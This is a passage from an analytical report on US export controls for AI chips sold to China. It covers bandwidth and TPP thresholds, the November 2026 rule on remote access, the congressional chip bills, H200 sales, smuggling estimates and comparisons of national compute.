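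Under the definition of memory bandwidth, traffic can count as interconnect bandwidth when a chip reads another chip's DRAM over an external link. Exporters have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rules don't limit it. This makes little difference for now, because the H200's links carry 900 GB/s in both directions combined, less than a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

The other, larger gap in the 6,500 GB/s limit is that it counts only DRAM bandwidth, while some chips for fast decode keep a model's weights in static memory on the processor itself. By its maker's figures, Groq's first chip reads its static memory at 80 TB/s, ten times a B200's memory bandwidth, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero and its TPP is about 6,000. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them. Officials reviewing a licence can consider all this, but the limit does not require them to.

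Some conditions concern how the chips are used, not how fast they are. An applicant must list any cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A Chinese cloud provider that receives the chips needs the bureau's approval to share model weights trained on them with users the application didn't disclose. The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume refusal for a Chinese company's data centre in another country.

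### November 2026: the whole data centre

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS has required licences since November 2023 to ship the hardware to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. But a Norwegian or Malaysian cloud company could buy chips for its own data centre and rent them to Chinese customers.

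The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to such companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Officials review licence applications case by case.

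The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already added up TPP across chips. It would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. That count matches the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832. The same quota would have covered about 158,000 A100s or 22,000 B200s. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it.

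The new threshold is about 1/66 of that quota. The next table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold and what those chips provide in total. The last column is a calculated upper bound on Llama-3-70B's output in BF16, assuming eight chips per server and each server handling 32 requests of 8,192 tokens.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Total memory bandwidth, PB/s | Total memory, TB | Decode, thousand tokens per second |
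|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,404 | 4.9 | 192 | 690 |
| H100 | 758 | 2.5 | 61 | 360 |
| H200 | 758 | 3.6 | 107 | 520 |
| B200 | 334 | 2.7 | 64 | 380 |
| B300 | 223 | 1.8 | 64 | 250 |
| Rubin | 86 | 1.7 | 25 | 230 |

A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. The A100s have nearly twice the H100s' total bandwidth and three times their memory, although the rule treats the two groups as equal. The reason is the A100's lower ridge point. For a chip whose TPP is 16 times its BF16 speed, 12 million TPP is 750,000 TFLOP/s, so:

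total bandwidth at the threshold = 750,000 TFLOP/s / ridge point

Halving the ridge point doubles the bandwidth that a data centre can offer without a licence. At the November rental prices, the A100s would cost about $3,900 an hour, compared with $2,350 for the H100s, and would draw about twice as much power. But a customer who mostly wants decode would still get more bandwidth per dollar from the A100s.

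For training in BF16, the first four rows are about equal. At 40% of peak speed, each group could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, about two fifths of the estimated total for training Llama-3-70B. A developer could therefore train that model in roughly eight months without any data centre exceeding the threshold. Rubins would take more than twice as long in BF16, because their TPP reflects their speed in smaller formats. The threshold is far too low for a frontier training run, but it allows a useful amount of inference.

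### What the threshold leaves out

Some chips fall outside the count. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips in the export-control category defined by the 2023 thresholds, and computers and other products containing them, but not HBM sold separately. The V100 and the H20 are below those thresholds, so on the natural reading a data centre could rent out any number of them to Chinese customers without a licence.

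The H20 is the more important omission. Even if the bureau added up the TPP of H20s, it would take 5,068 of them to exceed the threshold. Together they would have a bandwidth of 20 petabytes per second, eight times that of the H100s in the table. But Nvidia made the H20 for China, so there are probably few to rent in other countries.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Pretraining one model across several sites would almost certainly meet that description, because the chips must combine gradients at every step. Inference needs no such connection, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers and run a copy of its model at each. Generation for reinforcement learning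 is an intermediate case, since its servers only receive new weights and send back text. It isn't obvious that sending the same weights to five independent providers makes their data centres linked. The firm expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule also exempts one workload by name, so data centres need no licence to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The same servers could also run a language model, so enforcement depends on what the data centre knows about its customers rather than on any property of the hardware.

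ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may test this exemption. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the chips are in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale, which signed the contract with a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so 2,000 of them have a total of 72 million, six times the threshold. The chips may need no licence if they run recommendations for TikTok, but they need one if they train or run language models. Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

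Another part of the rule depends only on location. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it aims to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. But the January rule limits both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth for shipments to China, while the November threshold for rented chips counts only arithmetic.

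### Bills before Congress

Congress had not enacted chip controls of its own by early December 2026, but it was close to doing so through the annual defence bill. By October, the House of Representatives had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another, as Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to add three chip bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The negotiated text came out on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it contains all three, with final votes in both chambers still to come:

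- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Blackwell's class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment for making chips, and would press US allies to adopt controls similar to those of the United States.

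The AI Overwatch Act would turn the existing presumption against Blackwell exports into a ban that officials could not waive for a favoured buyer or chip. The ban's effect on text generation would depend on how the law defines Blackwell's class. If the definition used only TPP, the ban would not cover a Blackwell chip that had most of its arithmetic disabled but kept its full 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, twice that of the H20. The main obstacle to exporting that chip would then be the January rule's limit of 6,500 GB/s, which the bureau can change without Congress.

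## What restricting hardware can and cannot withhold

A government can limit the quality of the chips another country gets, the number it gets, or the use of chips abroad by that country's companies. The table gives estimates of how well each limit serves four common policy aims, based on how the work involved uses a chip.

| Aim | Limit on chip quality | Limit on total quantity | Limit on remote access |
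|---|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier training | Raises the cost and the number of chips needed | Strong, because it caps the operations available | Strong if imports are also limited |
| Limit mass deployment | Weak unless it covers memory bandwidth | Strong, because it caps tokens per day | Moderate, because small data centres can share the work |
| Limit reinforcement learning | Slows updates but hardly affects generation | Strong | Moderate, for the same reason |
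| Deny any capable use | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Hardware limits work best against frontier training, which needs a very large number of operations within a few months. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 B200s, matching their BF16 speed would take about 280,000 Ascend 910Cs at peak speed, or about 380,000 at 60% of an H100's speed, the figure DeepSeek researchers reported for the 910C. McGuire cites the 60% figure as evidence about training, but Somala describes it as an inference result, so it is an unreliable guide to training speed. McGuire's median estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025 is 400,000 chips. The chips' lower speed alone doesn't rule out such a run, but supply was so limited that China could have equipped only about one at a time from that year's production.

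Mass deployment is harder to limit because so many suitable chips are already in place. IFP counts 1.46 million H20s. By the earlier bound of 4,500 tokens per second for eight H20s, they could generate at most 820 million tokens per second with Llama-3-70B, or about 70,000 tokens a day for each of a billion users. Real output would be far lower, and the bound leaves out prefill, but a quarter of that daily amount would cover ordinary chat. It would not cover a billion people using agents heavily, since one agent in the earlier example wrote 25,000 tokens for a single job.

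In reinforcement learning, stronger chips can make weaker ones more useful. Eight H100s running updates can process the attempts generated by about 13 H20s. A company with 10,000 H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, could therefore keep roughly 16,000 H20s busy. The same H200s are worth less to a company that has no H20s.

No limit on hardware can prevent all use of capable models. An 80-gigabyte A100 can run gpt-oss 120B, and anyone can download the model's weights. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the chips in China at the end of 2025 had the combined arithmetic speed of about 1.9 million H100s. If controls had removed 99% of that, the rest could still run nearly 800 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each on three eight-chip servers.

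### The case for banning the H20

Somala argued for a ban because inference had become a way to improve models as well as serve them. Reasoning models get better answers by generating more tokens, and developers train the next model on the best of those answers. Agents and automated researchers also need a lot of inference. Rules aimed at training would therefore miss a growing share of AI progress.

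Somala estimates that hardware controls take one to two years to have their full effect, because companies stockpile chips before a ban. The delay is longer for inference, since older chips stay useful for it. A government that waited until inference was clearly decisive would have to wait years more for existing chips to wear out.

Evidence since then supports much of this. Using H20s alongside H800s, with the H800s handling the updates, has cut the cost of reinforcement learning, and A100s still rented for several times their running cost in late 2026. But Somala's claim that a chip one generation old delivers 60 to 70% of current inference performance holds only for some workloads. The A100 has 61% of the H100's memory bandwidth, which is consistent with the claim, but in SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek-R1, the H200 had only between a sixth and a fifth of the GB200's throughput per chip.

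Long-context inference with DeepSeek's latent attention is memory-bound on the H100 but compute-bound on the H20, so Somala's argument that it stays memory-bound and older chips therefore remain competitive doesn't hold for the H20. Latent attention's arithmetic intensity is well above the ridge points of the H20 and the A100, so longer contexts make both chips more compute-bound. Sparse attention, which became common later, makes the H20 competitive again.

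Somala's argument is weakest on efficiency. Somala calculates that with a fifteenth of the United States' hardware and 30 times its efficiency, China could run twice as much inference. The 30 is close to Somala's estimate that OpenAI's o1 costs 27 times as much to use as DeepSeek's R1. That ratio compares different models, and the prices include the sellers' profit, so it doesn't measure efficiency alone. DeepSeek also published its methods and weights, so American companies could use them on better chips.

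### Do H200 sales add to China's computing power?

IFP and McGuire opposed H200 sales mainly because of the total computing power China would gain. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in a single year until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000. If one of them put its 2026 and 2027 chips in one data centre, that centre would have several times the capacity of the largest one operating in December 2025.

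IFP adds that H200s for China could displace Blackwell chips for American customers, because both need the same scarce memory and packaging. In that case, each sale would narrow the gap by giving China more chips and leaving fewer for American customers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that exports bring in revenue and jobs and spread American technology. In an interview covered by Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he said the rest of the world could then build on "American technology and standards". The administration has made a similar case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to the American technology stack. According to McGuire, worry about competition from Huawei also contributed to the H200 decision. President Trump still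 excluded Blackwell, saying that no other country would get the most advanced chips.

The two sides disagree most about whether an H200 sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total supply. For now, it probably adds to the supply. IFP expects Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand, so Huawei can sell whatever it makes. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Losing a customer to Nvidia would not have changed how many chips Huawei finished.

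Selling Nvidia chips to China could still slow Huawei, because engineers who write software for Nvidia chips aren't improving the software for Huawei's. IFP replies that Beijing already makes developers work on Huawei chips, even when they have access to Nvidia's. DeepSeek, for example, tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips while it owned H800s and could rent Blackwells. But that example also shows how much a company loses when the government pushes it to use worse tools, so it doesn't prove that access to Nvidia chips makes no difference.

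In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, disputes the dependence argument more broadly. He points out that China built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable US controls to provoke it. Selling chips to Chinese cloud companies could also help them take customers in other countries from American companies. The industry examples show that China seeks self-reliance even without controls, but not whether controls make it invest faster.

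If China already had all the chips it needs, as Huang claims, Chinese companies would have little reason to want the H200s that are supposed to keep them dependent. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

### Why H100-equivalents mislead

Estimates of national computing power usually convert every chip into H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak speed in FP8 or INT8 by the H100's. This is a reasonable measure for training but, like TPP, it leaves out memory bandwidth.

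The table compares the usual measure with the same calculation for bandwidth. The last column divides the second figure by the first. The 910C's arithmetic figure comes from IFP's comparison with the H200.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by bandwidth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.3 |
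| B300 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 1.1 |
| Rubin | 8.84 | 5.73 | 0.65 |

A forecaster who compares chips by arithmetic throughput therefore underrates the H20 in memory-bound work and overrates Rubin. They also underrate a country with older and restricted chips relative to one with the newest, because the older and restricted chips have more memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent.

For China the difference is large. If nearly all the 1.46 million H20s are there, they make up about 12% of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's estimates, but up to half of the bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, China's chips would equal at least 3.4 million H100s. These rough figures assume the other chips have at least as much bandwidth per operation as the H100, which is true of every chip in the table except Rubin.

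ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes a different objection by comparing two imaginary countries, each with two million H100-equivalents. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few tightly connected data centres. Huaweiopolis reaches the same total with a huge number of weaker chips and perhaps 50,000 good ones. Nvidiana can train much larger models, but Huaweiopolis could have the advantage in memory-bound inference because weaker chips tend to have more memory bandwidth for the same arithmetic speed.

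### Recounting the American lead

IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The lower figure counts Blackwell chips at their FP8 speed, and the higher one at their FP4 speed.

Measured by bandwidth instead of 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio falls from 21 to roughly 17.5, assuming the American chips are B300s and the Chinese ones are 910Cs. By IFP's figures, a B300 has 3 times the 910C's speed in 8-bit arithmetic but only 2.5 times its bandwidth. The figure of 49 has no bandwidth equivalent, because FP4 circuits speed up only arithmetic.

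The size of the American lead depends more on the measure used once H200 sales begin. With unrestricted exports, IFP's report puts the lead at 1.3 to 4.0 times in FP8 (its summary gives 1.2 as the low end) and 2.1 to 6.7 times in FP4. An H200 has 44% of a B300's FP8 speed but 60% of its bandwidth. If H200s made up most of China's new chips, the American lead in bandwidth would be roughly 0.95 to 2.9 times. At the low end of that range, the United States could lose its lead in memory-bound inference while keeping one in training.

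McGuire compares output only by total processing performance (TPP) and acknowledges this limitation. Under generous assumptions, he puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With the same chip counts, Huawei's 2025 share would be about 8% if measured by memory bandwidth. That is still very small, so bandwidth doesn't support the claim that Huawei is catching up either. McGuire expects that counting FP8 and FP4 speeds would widen the American lead further, particularly for inference. This is true for prefill, but decode benefits from these formats mostly because they make the weights smaller, and the 910C can store smaller weights too.

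Memory bandwidth isn't a complete measure of inference capacity either. The GB300 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth, but it also has larger memory and faster links, and SemiAnalysis measured its throughput on DeepSeek-R1 at up to 36 times the H100's. An accurate forecast of inference capacity would need measured throughput for particular models and response speeds. Epoch AI has made a start by estimating the total memory bandwidth of the chips shipped each quarter. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although their bandwidths differ. This barely affects Epoch AI's counts of operations, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

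### Few H200s reached China

The predictions about H200 sales have not yet been properly tested because few of the chips have reached China. President Trump approved the sales in December 2025 in return for 25% of the revenue. Washington had licensed about ten companies by May 2026, but China's National Development and Reform Commission had to approve each purchase and let almost nothing through, according to Tom's Hardware (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

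ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that each had US permission to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing, to support domestic chipmakers, wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware, regulators suggested Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them. Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

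Those 20,000 chips are less than 1% of the three million in McGuire's scenario, but they are still useful. At 40% of peak speed, each company's 10,000 chips could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, several times Patel and Singh's estimate for training Llama-3-70B.

Beijing's restrictions partly support the dependence argument. A government that limits imports to protect its chipmakers presumably thinks that imports would hurt them, as Nvidia's supporters say. But the restrictions also mean that Washington can't create dependence just by offering chips. McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Eight months of restrictions on a much better chip fit that explanation less well, although Feith suggests that some in Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell.

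By the summer, US licensing was not the main obstacle to delivering H200s to China. Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The small number of deliveries is therefore weak evidence of how well US controls work.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes any estimate of what export controls withhold less reliable. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

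*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest figure, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the power use implied by SemiAnalysis' cost figures, that is about 1.1 million H100s, or 700,000 GB300s, which are equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. Both totals are in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, but they cover most of an additional year.

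The public evidence that AI servers are smuggled into China comes from trade statistics. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers. Weaker evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships it. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

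Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that comes to about 220,000 chips drawing 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts. Public statistics for 2026 therefore support less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and private data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a narrower comparison for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

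Nvidia's Jensen Huang once said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questions in Congress in December 2026, Huang admitted that some had ended up there but said Nvidia had not known. His admission doesn't help to choose between the estimates.

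All these figures show that restricted chips get past the controls, but the controls still have an effect. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and a developer can't easily gather 100,000 of them in one place unnoticed. They are therefore better suited to inference and experiments than to the largest training runs.

### Rented chips and delayed models

Renting abroad avoids some of those problems. Chinese companies could also sometimes buy the chips themselves. Feith explains that the Biden administration moved the restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries abroad into the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. For about a year afterwards, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy Blackwell servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

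The remote-access rule of November 2026 led Moonshot to cancel a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the November rent of $7.59 an hour per chip, that sum would pay for about 2,300 B300s for a year. Over that year, they could perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16 at 40% of peak speed. The loss therefore matters for training even though the number of chips is small.

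People familiar with Moonshot expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from unnamed sources, a week after the rule took effect. It suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, but it can't show whether the company will adapt by finding other chips, training smaller models, or some other means.

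Delays can be hard to attribute to one cause, as with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights from another Chinese developer, Z.AI. The company had planned to release it in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many weights and, according to the company, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better design can offset part of a hardware shortage, at least for a while.

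The success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similarly ambiguous. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes K3 as approaching leading US systems despite limited computing resources. If Moonshot had used only permitted chips, this would be strong evidence that controls can't hold back a good developer. But White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of using GB300s in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). If the accusation is true, K3 mostly shows that access was easy to get. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for a significantly larger successor, as one would expect if chips were still the constraint.

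A Huawei-led team fine-tuned a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, so Chinese hardware can handle very large models. But fine-tuning takes far fewer operations than pretraining. At 40% of peak speed, the same 1,000 chips would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A frontier model pretrained entirely on Ascends would be much stronger evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, and DeepSeek's V5 may become the first test of this.

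### Public research computing

Governments also use old chips to widen access. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives researchers computing time on public and donated systems. One of the machines for its first projects was Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 V100s that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2018 until November 2024.

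Summit equalled about 3,500 H100s in peak 16-bit arithmetic but about 7,400 in memory bandwidth, so it was relatively better suited to generating text from existing models than to training new ones. Researchers could generate text to test how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake, for example.

Small training experiments were also feasible. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. At 40% of peak speed, 1% of Summit would have needed about 40 days. A university group with that share could compare training data or methods, though it could complete only a few runs at that size. Studying what happens inside a model, or fine-tuning one with small added matrices, takes much less computing power.

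Limited memory ruled out other work. Most of Summit's V100s had 16 gigabytes each, so a server with six of them had 96. With 4-bit weights, gpt-oss 120B would fit on one server if someone wrote suitable kernels. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 15 servers. Because the network between servers was much slower than the links inside them, the model would run too slowly for most experiments with agents.

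V100s also can't support research on the newest training methods, because they lack circuits for BF16, FP8 and FP4. A researcher can simulate FP4's rounding errors on an old chip to study how they affect a small model, but can't measure how much time FP4 saves. A public machine of Summit's size couldn't reproduce frontier training either. In theory, all of Summit's chips could have completed a run of 10²⁵ operations in 84 days, but nobody else could have used the machine during that time, and recent frontier runs are far larger.
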